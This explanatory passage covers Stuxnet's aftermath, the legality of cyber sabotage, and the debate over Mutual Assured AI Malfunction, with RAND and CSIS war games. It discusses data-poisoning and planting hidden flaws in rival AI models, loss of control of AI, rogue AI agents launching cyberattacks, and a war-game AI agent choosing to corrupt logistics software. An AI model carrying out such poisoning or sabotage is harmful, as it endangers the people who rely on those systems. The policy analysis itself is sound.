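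A group calling itself the Cutting Sword of Justice claimed responsibility and said it was punishing the Saudi royal family for crimes against humanity. American intelligence officials blamed Iran but offered no specific evidence, according to *Shamoon (2012)*, a page from NATO CCDCOE, the NATO-affiliated cyber defense center in Estonia. An insider with privileged access to Aramco's network had released the malware.

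In its secret memo, the NSA treated Iran's responsibility for the Aramco attack as a fact. It called the attack the first destructive cyberattack it had observed from Iran and wrote that Iran had shown "a clear ability to learn from the capabilities and actions of others". The same sentence refers to the April 2012 attack on Iran's oil industry, which the NSA considered similar to the one on Aramco, though people often read it as an admission that Stuxnet had taught Iran to attack. Anderson and Sadjadpour identify the malware in the April attack as Flame and Wiper. The Intercept concluded more broadly that Western attacks, including Stuxnet, had helped Iran improve.

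The methods also suggest that Iran copied something other than Stuxnet, since flooding a website and erasing disks require neither knowledge of industrial controllers nor a test plant full of centrifuges. If Iran learned from Stuxnet, it may have learned less about how to build a similar weapon than about its need for a cyber force.

In 2005, five years before Stuxnet was discovered, the Revolutionary Guards proposed an Iranian cyber army to fight opponents at home, according to the Strategic Studies Institute's *Iran's Emergence as a Cyber Power*, which still calls Stuxnet the catalyst that changed Iran's cyber development. Iran's Cyber Defense Command has operated since November 2010, only five months after the worm's discovery. Stuxnet probably made Iran invest more in cyber operations and direct more of them abroad, but Iran would have had some offensive capability without it.

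### What datasets of cyber incidents show

Iran's reaction is only one case. The political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness studied a larger set, the publicly known cyber incidents between rival states from 2001 to 2011. They found 110 incidents in 45 disputes, an average of between two and three per dispute. Only 20 of the 126 active rivalries they studied had any cyber conflict, and most incidents were minor. The low number of incidents per dispute suggests that long cycles of attack and reply were rare.

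A later version covers 272 major operations from 2000 to 2016. About 54 percent were espionage, 33 percent were disruption and 13 percent aimed to degrade the target's capabilities. In a paper for the Cato Institute, Valeriano and a colleague argued that states mostly use covert cyber operations to manage escalation and deter future attacks. They recommended that the United States limit its own operations and concentrate on defense. The Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* announced the next version, which extends the data to 2020.

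These counts are evidence against the prediction that one major cyberattack would unleash a wave of destructive replies. They are weaker evidence that attackers are safe from retaliation. Valeriano collected incidents from press reports, and Washington Monthly noted that publicly known attacks may not be representative. One architect of Olympic Games compared the most elegant attacks to the most elegant bank frauds, which a victim may never notice. A dataset published in 2014 could not include fast16, for example, because nobody had publicly analyzed it yet.

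A government may retaliate in other ways, such as by acting through an armed group or expanding the program the attacker wanted to stop. To look for wider effects, the researchers compared the incidents with weekly data on conflict and cooperation between the states involved, as they explained on Duck of Minerva, a political science blog. This comparison can show whether relations worsened after an attack but can't easily show why, because rivals usually have several quarrels at once.

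In a roundtable published by H-Diplo/ISSF, Lindsay questioned the researchers' repeated claim that states hold back from extreme attacks because they fear military retaliation. States may also hold back because such attacks are difficult, as he had argued about Stuxnet. This matters to anyone planning sabotage because restraint that comes from a lack of skill would disappear as rivals improved.

### From sabotage to open war

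Iran's nuclear program grew after Stuxnet, and some writers have treated the growth as a response. A Cato Institute commentary suggests that the attacks spurred Iran to produce more enriched uranium, because output rose during them. But the timing alone doesn't show that the attacks caused the increase. Iran seems not to have known about the sabotage for most of that period, and it had thousands of idle centrifuges it could use. In February 2010, four months before the worm was discovered, Iran announced that it would start enriching to 20 percent, saying it needed fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. Damaged cascades stood disconnected at Natanz at the time.

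In July 2015 Iran agreed with six world powers to limit its uranium enrichment to 3.67 percent in return for relief from sanctions. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018 and restored the sanctions. In mid-2020 a fire damaged centrifuges at Natanz, and Middle Eastern and Western sources told The New York Times that Israel had planted a bomb. After assassins killed the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh that November, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring enrichment to 20 percent.

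Another explosion hit Natanz on April 11, 2021, while diplomats in Vienna were trying to restore the agreement. It destroyed the independent power supply for the centrifuges and damaged thousands of them. American and Israeli officials first attributed the damage to an Israeli cyberattack, but later reports described explosives, and Iran ruled out a cyberattack. Israel did not confirm any role. By November, inspectors found that Iran was feeding uranium into 28 of the 31 installed cascades of IR-1 centrifuges and all eight cascades of two newer types.

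The evidence that sabotage provoked a reaction is better in this case. After the explosion, President Hassan Rouhani announced that Iran would install more advanced centrifuges and raise enrichment again. Iran increased enrichment from 20 to 60 percent and restricted inspectors' access to Natanz. But it was also bargaining over sanctions and had said it would reverse its earlier steps if the sanctions ended, so the explosion may have given it a reason to do something it already found useful.

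The move to 60 percent was larger than it sounds. Ignoring losses, a plant that starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium has to remove about 992 atoms of uranium-238 to reach 90 percent. The table shows how many of those atoms it still has to remove at each enrichment level.

| Enrichment | Atoms left, including 7 of uranium-235 | Still to remove for 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 3.67 percent | 191 | 183 |
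| 20 percent | 35 | 27 |
| 60 percent | 12 | 4 |

Israel began bombing Iran on June 13, 2025, and American aircraft and a submarine struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on June 22. Estimates of how long the attacks delayed Iran's nuclear program differed as widely as they had after Stuxnet. American officials estimated about two years, while the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency estimated a few months in a leaked assessment. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again. A ceasefire lasted from April 8 to July 8, when fighting resumed. Nuclear sites were among the targets, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

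The bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, but nobody outside Iran can now measure what remains. On June 12, 2025, Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on June 13, the day the bombing began. In November 2026 the agency reported that it still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites or accounted for its highly enriched uranium. In March the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said he believed that a significant amount of the uranium was in tunnels at Isfahan.

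Sabotage therefore did not permanently replace war. It is harder to say whether it postponed one. As American officials had hoped, Israel did not bomb Natanz in the years after Stuxnet, and diplomacy produced an agreement. These events are consistent with a successful delay, and the agreement's later collapse had more to do with the American withdrawal than with any failure of the worm. But by most reasonable calculations Iran lost only months of production to Stuxnet, and the agreement came five years after the worm was discovered. Israel's cabinet discussions would be better evidence of why it held back than this sequence of events.

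The later sabotage did more than Stuxnet to damage diplomacy, the alternative to war. European Union officials warned that the 2021 explosion endangered the Vienna talks, which eventually stalled. Iran went on to enrich uranium closer to weapons grade, and inspectors had less access. Inspectors had remained in place after Stuxnet, which is why outsiders could check its effects.

### Whether Stuxnet was a use of force

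The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other, except in self-defense against an armed attack or when the Security Council authorizes it. The Charter does not define "force" or "armed attack". In the *Tallinn Manual*, published in March 2013, about 20 legal experts tried to apply these terms to cyber operations. A NATO-affiliated center in Estonia invited the experts to do this work, but the manual does not state the policy of NATO or any government.

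The experts decided that a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional operation that would count as one. Under this test, it does not matter whether an attacker breaks a centrifuge with a bomb or with code. Michael Schmitt, the manual's lead author, told The Washington Times (2013) that the group unanimously considered Stuxnet an act of force.

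For less obvious cases, the manual lists eight factors likely to influence how governments classify an operation. Stuxnet fits some of them well, since it destroyed equipment, entered a closely guarded plant and acted directly on the machines. It fits others less well. The manual gives more weight to quick and measurable effects, but Stuxnet worked over months, and outsiders still can't say exactly how many centrifuges it broke. Even so, the experts thought that physical damage was enough unless it was trivial.

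The experts disagreed about whether Stuxnet was also an "armed attack". The International Court of Justice reserves that term for the gravest uses of force, and the experts could not say exactly how much destruction it requires. Some thought the broken centrifuges were enough. If they are right, Iran could have used necessary and proportionate force in self-defense. If not, it was limited to milder responses. The United States has long rejected this distinction and maintains that any unlawful use of force can trigger self-defense. On that view, Iran would have had a right to respond with force if Stuxnet was unlawful.

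The attackers' best legal defense would be that they acted in self-defense to prevent an attack on them. The manual leaves that possibility open, but this defense normally requires that an attack be imminent. Iran was making low-enriched uranium under inspection, and American intelligence agencies believed it had stopped its weapons work in 2003. Iran was also defying Security Council resolutions requiring it to suspend enrichment, but those resolutions did not authorize other states to use force.

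James Lewis, a scholar at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told The Washington Times that the experts were "writing way ahead of practice", because states had not yet had enough conflict in cyberspace to develop rules. He pointed out that NATO had not invoked its mutual defense clause when hackers crippled Estonian networks in 2007, but Estonia is a poor comparison because those attacks broke no machinery. *In Defense of Stuxnet* (Lewis, 2012) argues more convincingly that sabotage may involve force without being an act of war. *The Degrees of Force Exercised in the Cyber Battlespace* similarly classifies Olympic Games as a use of force but not as armed conflict.

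Iran's reported replies would be hard to defend legally. A state that suffers an unlawful act may take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps meant to make the offender stop. It must normally first demand that the offender stop, and it may act only against the state responsible. Iran did not publicly present the bank attacks as countermeasures. Saudi Arabia was not responsible for Stuxnet, so the attack on Aramco could not have been a countermeasure.

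### Secrecy, silence and customary law

No government has formally adopted the experts' view of Stuxnet. NATO CCDCOE's *Use of force* quotes one government as saying that no state is known to have claimed that a cyberattack broke the ban on force, and that lawyers should therefore be cautious about comparing cyberattacks with physical ones. Two years after Stuxnet's discovery, Foltz (2012) found little academic discussion of whether it was a use of force.

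Stuxnet shows at most what two states were willing to do in secret. It did little to form a legal rule, because the United States and Israel never offered a legal justification for other states to accept or reject. Their silence might even suggest that they doubted the attack was lawful, although they also had plenty of operational reasons to keep it secret.

Other states' silence could still carry legal weight. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, concluded in 2018 that a failure to react over time can be evidence that states accept a practice as law, provided they were able to react and the circumstances called for it. One could argue that governments had years to object that the attack was illegal, since Iran knew by late 2010 that someone had attacked its centrifuges and Olympic Games was public knowledge by June 2012. One could then infer that they tolerate limited,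 deniable sabotage, perhaps because they want to keep the option for themselves.

After an explosion at Natanz in April 2021, Iranian Foreign Minister Mohammad Javad Zarif wrote to the UN Secretary-General and called the attack a war crime. Iran evidently did not accept sabotage of its nuclear plants as lawful, so its earlier restraint over Stuxnet is easier to explain by embarrassment, uncertainty about the attacker or a wish to avoid pressure to retaliate. Other countries had less reason to protest, because the worm did little harm to most of the computers it infected.

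If governments repeatedly let destructive cyberattacks pass without calling them "force", their silence might change what the term covers, but it would not cancel the UN Charter's ban on force. A single operation that nobody admits to is weak evidence that the meaning has changed.

### Data poisoning and rival AI programs

Lawyers have applied this reasoning to artificial intelligence. In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen summarize their 2024 chapter on whether the United States could lawfully sabotage China's AI development. They focus on data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the examples an AI system learns from so that the system gives wrong results.

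Corn and Jensen argue that the United States could not justify sabotaging China's AI research as self-defense, because the research is very unlikely to amount to an armed attack or an imminent one. In most cases the sabotage would not qualify as a countermeasure either, because the research does not unlawfully interfere in American affairs. The operation would therefore have to be lawful in itself.

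They think data poisoning could often be legal. Corrupting data usually breaks nothing physical, so it would probably fall short of a use of force. The rule against intervention forbids a state to coerce another over matters that the other may decide freely. In their view, whether poisoning is coercive depends on the attacker's intent. An operation might be unlawful if the United States meant to dictate China's actions or deprive it of a protected right. But they find no rule that bans cyber sabotage as such, and they conclude that carefully designed operations could be legal, though they don't recommend any.

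Poisoning a rival's data might count as intervention under Corn and Jensen's test. A government would do it to stop the rival from carrying out a national technology policy, and a state seems free to choose such a policy for itself. The more the sabotage succeeded, the more it would resemble coercion. Corn and Jensen could reply that coercion means forcing someone to choose differently, and that a victim who never notices the sabotage makes no such choice. But by that reasoning, a state could escape the rule by hiding its attack well.

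Data poisoning may have effects outside the computer. The *Tallinn Manual*'s experts would count all reasonably foreseeable consequences, such as illness caused by an attack on a water treatment plant. A poisoned model might later help to run a hospital, a power grid or a weapon. If people foreseeably died as a result, the operation could amount to force even though the attacker had only changed data. Attackers may not know where a rival will use a model or who else will copy it. The makers of fast16 reduced a similar risk by making the malware act only on simulations with very specific properties, but nobody can be sure what the engineers did with the false results.

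Governments also disagree about whether a cyber operation that involves neither coercion nor force can violate sovereignty. Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that he was not persuaded that any sovereignty rule prohibited such operations. France took the opposite position in 2019. Under the French view, breaking into a Chinese laboratory's network to corrupt its data could be unlawful no matter how carefully the attacker limited the effects.

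Corn and Jensen cite a long history of peacetime sabotage, including the 1916 explosion at Black Tom, a depot in New York Harbor where German agents destroyed munitions bound for the Allies. This history shows that states commit sabotage, but not that the law permits it. A joint American and German claims commission ruled in 1939 that Germany was responsible for Black Tom.

Their argument also covers only operations that leave equipment intact. Malware that wrecked the chips or cooling machinery in a data center would be much closer to Stuxnet, and the *Tallinn Manual*'s experts would probably call it force. Ruining a long training run without damaging the machines would fall between these cases. The experts disagreed about whether a cyberattack that crashed a stock exchange would be an armed attack, because some did not count financial loss as damage. A company that lost months of computation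 would suffer much the same kind of harm.

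## Arguments and war games about sabotaging rival AI projects

Corn and Jensen asked whether the law would let the United States sabotage China's AI research. A separate debate is about whether governments would carry out such sabotage, and whether fear of it could keep them from racing ahead of each other.

### The MAIM proposal

Most of this debate responds to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They expect that no great power would let a rival alone build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every field. States would threaten to sabotage the project and would do so if necessary. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name that echoes Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the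 Cold War situation in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

They argue that a state will see a rival's bid for superintelligence as a threat to its survival. The state can watch the project and disable it, by means that range from covert interference with training runs to physical attacks on data centers. Because the rival knows this, it holds back. They conclude that the resulting standoff is safer than an open race.

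*Superintelligence Strategy* calls MAIM "the default", which is a prediction, but it also recommends MAIM and suggests ways to make it more stable. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's review for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, treats the prediction and the recommendation as separate claims, since states might sabotage each other's projects even if it were bad policy.

The case for MAIM rests partly on the history of nuclear programs. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposed MAIM, likens cyberattacks on AI projects to Stuxnet and recalls that American officials in the 1960s considered acting against China's nuclear program. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a later defense, compares MAIM to American efforts to preempt Iran's program. These cases are good evidence that governments consider sabotage and sometimes commit it, but not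 that the prospect of sabotage makes a rival stop. The United States did not attack China's program, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Iran kept enriching uranium after Stuxnet, and enriched it further after the explosion of April 2021.

### Whether a rival would fear for its survival

The fear depends on what Hendrycks and Khoja call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation designs the next. A small lead could then grow very quickly. They think the winner might develop new weapons so fast that even a nuclear arsenal would no longer protect its rivals, and the rivals could not rely on its promises. The developer might also lose control of the AI, which would endanger its allies too.

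Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that one country would get so far ahead. They say that the United States led from 2022 to 2025, but that China stayed only about six months behind. China might also steal the finished model, and both countries could probably protect their nuclear forces well enough to keep the ability to strike back. A commenter on their essay agrees that the gap in ability is what matters, but points out that a lead of a few months could become a very large gap if research sped up sharply. That is a fair answer, though the premise that one country would get far ahead then depends on a forecast of how fast AI research will accelerate.

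Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organization RAND, rejects that forecast. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so no single moment would give one country the power to dominate. He adds that, by most reports, Chinese experts don't see a moment of deep strategic disadvantage approaching and instead expect a gradual competition in which putting AI to use counts as much as having the best model. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to the danger as American ones. These are all outsiders' accounts, and Beijing would have reasons to hide either alarm or indifference.

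A government that feared a rival's AI project might feel entitled to attack it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) quotes an argument that the trailing state would feel justified because no treaty protects other countries' independence once one country has such powerful AI. The paper also gives reasons for the trailing state to wait: it could steal the leader's research, or it might still expect to win.

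### Watching a rival's progress

Even with inspectors at Natanz, specialists still disagree about how much damage Stuxnet did. No international agency inspects AI laboratories in the same way.

Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, thinks MAIM is weakest in its reliance on observing a rival's progress. Spies can follow a rival's chips and data centers, but progress also comes from better algorithms and better use of data, which are harder to see. His example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek built for much less than American competitors were spending. Its release in January 2025 surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations. Progress might also come faster than intelligence services can report it, and the work is spread over many laboratories and sites. The spying that MAIM requires is also hard to tell apart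 from stealing the technology, so it could itself cause a crisis.

A government could misjudge a rival's AI project in either direction. Arnold imagines the United States seeing China stockpile advanced chips for a national cloud service, mistaking this for a race to superintelligence and attacking. The United States could also miss a real breakthrough. Since missing one might be fatal, a frightened government would lean toward attacking on weak evidence. Each side would know that the other was reasoning like this, which would give both a motive to attack first.

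In *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis worried that a recursion might produce superintelligence in only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections this takes months or years, long enough for rivals to notice and act. They also argue that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence. This is true if frightened states would attack whether or not anyone had adopted MAIM. But a government that has announced its readiness to sabotage others will be under more pressure to act on doubtful intelligence than one that has made no threat.

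*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that states could improve this evidence by deliberately getting a better view of each other's projects, and Hendrycks and Khoja favor inspections of data centers. However, the IAEA could measure Iran's uranium because Iran had accepted inspections under a treaty, whereas *Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM as a source of stability that doesn't require long treaty negotiations. Hendrycks and Khoja say that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaties, but they concede that the more stable forms include verification and enforcement.

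Even with good information, a state would have to decide what justifies an attack. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a developer could add computing power gradually and never take a step that clearly called for a response. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as the threshold and argue that vague thresholds can also deter. They observe that the United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring retaliation, and nobody has taken the grid down. Still, attacking a power grid is plainly hostile, while companies build data centers and train models as ordinary business.

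### Natanz and an AI project compared

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI projects are easy to disable because the largest data centers cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, most laboratories have lax security, and the supply of the best chips depends on a fragile chain of companies. Some differences from Natanz, though, favor the defender.

| | Natanz in 2009 | A leading AI project |
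|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | One plant | A few large data centers for one project, but many more in the country |
| Replacing what is lost | Iran replaced about 1,000 machines within months | New chips keep arriving unless the attacker also stops production |
| One fragile component | The IR-1's rotor | Chip production, which lies outside the data center |
| Time to prepare | About three years from presidential approval to the main losses | Unknown, perhaps with only months of warning |
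| Surviving copies | Designs survive, but nobody can copy enriched uranium | One saved copy of the model preserves most of the work |

The number of targets depends on the aim. Delaney considers AI computing centralized enough to sabotage fairly easily, while Mazarr writes that an attacker would have to hit hundreds of AI-related targets, which neither country could do without nuclear weapons. Both could be right, since a few sites might be enough to interrupt one company's training run, but keeping a whole country from trying again would require a much longer target list. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares such a list to Cold War records of airfields and missile silos. It adds that a rival could also slow construction by stirring up local opposition to data centers and the power and water projects they need.

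The damage might also not last long. Suppose a country has 100 units of AI chips and its stock doubles every year. An attack that destroyed 90 percent of the chips but left the factories alone would remove 90 units. The factories would still add 100 units in the following year, then 200, then 400, which would soon outweigh the loss.

| Time after the attack | Stock without the attack | Stock after the attack | How far behind |
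|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 100 | 10 | 3 years 4 months |
| 1 year | 200 | 110 | 10 months |
| 2 years | 400 | 310 | 4 months |
| 3 years | 800 | 710 | 2 months |

The doubling rate is only an assumption, and the calculation leaves out research that the developer could not do in the meantime. Investors might also refuse to pay for new data centers that an enemy could destroy. But a government could reassign surviving chips from ordinary customers to its leading laboratory. Iran's idle centrifuges gave it a similar reserve at Natanz.

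An attacker could get a longer delay by stopping chip production. Hendrycks and Khoja believe powerful states could block the supply for months or years. But this would work best before the rival had installed the chips it needed, and at that stage there would be the least evidence that its project was dangerous. Stopping production would also hurt every other industry that uses advanced chips, probably including the attacker's own.

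The IR-1's unreliable rotors helped disguise the sabotage at Natanz. Individual chips in large data centers also fail, but operators expect this and regularly save copies of a model during training, so they can replace the hardware and resume from the last copy. Many chips depend on the same cooling and power systems, but a failure of those systems would be obvious and would usually not destroy the saved copies.

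Preparation may be the hardest part of Stuxnet to repeat. The long mapping and testing behind it worked because Natanz changed slowly, whereas AI companies replace their hardware and software much more often. If a recursion gave only months of warning, an attacker would need to have access long before it knew whether the project was dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that military cyber units prepare such attacks anyway. That may be true, but the target could discover the preparations during a quiet period and mistake them for the start of an attack.

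The last difference, and the one that most favors the defender, is that a trained AI model is a file that can be copied, while a broken centrifuge has to be rebuilt. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that a thief can compress a model and carry off a single copy. The developer could likewise keep copies in places the attacker doesn't know about. Destroying a data center would slow work on the next model and limit how many copies of the current one could run, but it would not erase what the developer had learned.

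Secret corruption could get around backups, because the saved copies would be corrupt too. Delaney suggests that an attacker might plant hidden flaws in a model, or merely claim to have done so, to deter the victim from using it for military purposes. This kind of sabotage is closer to fast16 than to Stuxnet. It would be hard to sustain, since developers test their models constantly and could compare suspicious results with those from an older version.

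### Whether the threat would make a rival stop

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a developer will give up its program because it expects sabotage to make it fail. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question this in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They argue that a government loses its program whether it halts the work itself or a rival sabotages it, so it gives up little by trying, especially if it might succeed. Mazarr adds that a state that reached superintelligence before the attack could then prevent it.

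Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a rival that refuses to stop. The rival would have to spend money and time protecting its data centers, which would slow its research. Its refusal to negotiate would also show other states what it intended. This is a reasonable defense of sabotage as a way to cause delay, but it claims less than the original argument that the threat itself produces a stalemate.

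Critics also question whether anyone would dare to attack. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile attack on an American data center would be even riskier. Chinese leaders might prefer the uncertain danger of American dominance to a nuclear war.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a formula that helps to show what such a decision depends on. It describes a nuclear first strike. Let V be the value of success, π the probability of success, D the damage the attacker suffers if it fails, and I the cost of the attack. Attacking is worthwhile only if

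V > (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

If D is 100 and I is 1, an attack with a 10 percent chance of success requires a value above 910, but one with a 90 percent chance requires only about 12. Nuclear powers therefore deter each other by making sure that a first strike would probably fail. The paper argues that no such deterrent exists in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most tasks, because the loser could not strike back.

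MAIM is an attempt to supply the missing restraint. But the saboteur faces the same calculation, and its target still has nuclear weapons. A cyberattack lowers D if the victim is unlikely to respond with force, and it may also lower π. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. It answers the objection about nuclear war by arguing that V could be enormous. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a state might do so again if it saw that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

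Delaney estimates probabilities for a scenario in which the United States leads and China is the saboteur. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China will act and delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 percent.

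| | China expects to lose its power | China acts | The US backs down | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each estimate 10 points lower | 60% | 50% | 50% | 15% |
| Delaney's estimates | 70% | 60% | 60% | 25% |
| Each estimate 10 points higher | 80% | 70% | 70% | 39% |

These are one analyst's judgments, so the range in the table matters more than the middle figure. Even in the favorable case, the forecast is only for a delay. Delaney separately asks whether such a standoff would last for years or end when one side tried to build superintelligence in secret.

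### Secrecy against deterrence

A threat can deter only if the other side knows about it. Nuclear powers can display their missiles without making them less effective, but a government that shows a rival how it would get into a data center reveals which weaknesses to fix. Stuxnet, for example, became much less useful once researchers had found it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* avoids part of this problem by asking only that states collectively recognize their situation, which would let them keep particular methods secret. A country can have a reputation for sabotage without explaining its next operation, and Stuxnet gave the United States and Israel that reputation. However, a rival can't tell from it whether an attack would still work against its current systems. Delaney warns that the United States might dismiss a real Chinese threat as a bluff, because China has issued many "final warnings"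 that came to nothing.

Hendrycks and Khoja go further and say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution. A developer may abandon a project it expects to fail even if it would never learn who had sabotaged it. This makes sense for a project that its backers don't consider essential. It doesn't fit well with another part of their defense, in which the attacker uses early, limited attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. The warning works only if the rival notices the attack, realizes that it was deliberate and understands what the attacker objects to. Iran could learn nothing about American red lines while its centrifuges seemed to be breaking on their own.

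A state that mainly wants to delay its rival therefore has reason to stay hidden, while one that wants to send a warning has reason to be noticed. A state could try to do both by privately admitting the attack to the victim, but the victim would then look for the malware, and the attacker would have to give up that operation. A hidden attack could also lead the victim to accuse the wrong country. Wildeford and Delaney expect AI to make such mistakes more likely, because it could imitate another country's methods.

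Under MAIM, states would also limit their own defenses. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend that states avoid protecting AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney lists policies for people who prefer MAIM to an American race, including stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity so that rivals can see in and use cyberattacks instead of missiles. But the same gaps could let in thieves and terrorists, whom *Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes to keep away from advanced AI. It is hard to see how a company could leave its systems open to one foreign intelligence service and closed to everyone else.

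### Whether the standoff would be safer than a race

Game theory gives one reason for doubt. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, though both would do better if they cooperated. The invented numbers below show the game's structure, with the American payoff first in each pair and the Chinese payoff second.

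| | China holds back | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| The US holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| The US sabotages | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In Root's model, if China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by sabotaging it and 3 by cooperating. If China sabotages, the United States gets 1 by sabotaging and 0 by cooperating. Sabotage gives the higher payoff either way, and China faces the same choice, so both countries sabotage and end up with 1. Root finds this outcome dominant even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or preemptive strikes makes the incentives worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he includes dangers that both countries share, such as losing control of the AI.

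Root's single-round result supports the prediction that states would sabotage each other, but not the idea that the threat of sabotage would keep the peace, because both countries in that game carry out the attacks. *Superintelligence Strategy* needs something closer to his last model, in which both countries fear the technology itself.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) compares MAIM with the alternative and finds that both raise the risk of escalation. A standoff could allow time to make AI safe, but it would probably be temporary, because better chips and algorithms would make dangerous projects easier to carry out. The paper also notes that an order to hold back may not reach everyone who could start an attack. The escape of Stuxnet is a mild example, since the president's briefers were not sure who had last changed the code.

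Three other proposals would reduce the temptation to attack rather than organize it.

- Mazarr suggests that the United States and China promise not to preempt each other's AI progress. They would also harden, duplicate and spread out their AI systems so that no attack could succeed. He compares this to the protected nuclear forces that made a first strike pointless.
- Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want the United States to make its AI industry resilient and to prepare defenses against a rival's AI-enabled weapons. They do not aim to win the race or to slow it.
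- *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models how a leading state might convince a rival that it would not abuse its advantage. The rival decides whether to attack before it can find out if the promise was sincere.

The third proposal runs into a problem that Delaney describes. A promise a country makes before it dominates can hardly bind it afterwards, when nobody is left to enforce it. The other two conflict with MAIM, which needs projects to stay visible and vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a hidden, heavily protected race would cause panic. A rival could panic if it feared being dominated and could neither see nor stop the other side's project. But vulnerability did not calm Iran, which gave inspectors less access after the 2021 explosion.

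### What war games and surveys add

There has been no crisis over superintelligence to study, so researchers have simulated one. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise that tested how American advisers might respond to a Chinese AGI project. Participants advised the president under a simulated national security adviser. In the first round, intelligence reports said that China would spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, an American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked for government help.

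The participants' advice depended on what they believed about the technology. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive action, which would have required cutting short the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about the safety of AI were more willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with China. This fits the first premise of MAIM, because expecting dominance made participants more willing to risk stability. It also suggests that the reviews meant to catch mistakes might be among the first procedures a government cuts. The exercise can't show how likely sabotage is, because participants were told that a crisis existed and no real government had to face the consequences.

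A board game called Intelligence Rising puts players in charge of governments and AI companies, usually in four teams. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers found that players who think their government is falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the front-runner from deploying its AI. The players know the game is about an AI race, which may make them expect a dramatic ending.

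*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of another RAND exercise, in which a simulated National Security Council committee had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Such an attack would be especially dangerous under MAIM, because a government that expected sabotage from a rival might blame that rival first.

In *Red Kraken*, a cyber war game by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an AI agent played China. It first disrupted companies that move supplies for the US military. When the American side kept defending a broad range of systems, the agent turned to poorly defended AI software that planned shipments, and corrupted the information the software used to make decisions. The game shows that an AI agent can choose this kind of sabotage without a human suggesting it at that point. It is weak evidence of how China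 would act, because Chinese commanders may not make the same choices as an AI model.

Earlier studies of cyberattacks involved many more people but did not deal with AI projects. For *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran a war game with 580 players about a crisis between nuclear-armed states. Some teams had a secret way to attack the other side's nuclear command systems, some learned that their own systems were vulnerable, some had both, and some had neither. Fear of their own vulnerability did not make players rush to use nuclear weapons. Confidence in a secret cyberweapon was more dangerous because it encouraged broader attacks on the enemy's forces. A government sure that it could disable a rival's AI project might also attack more broadly.

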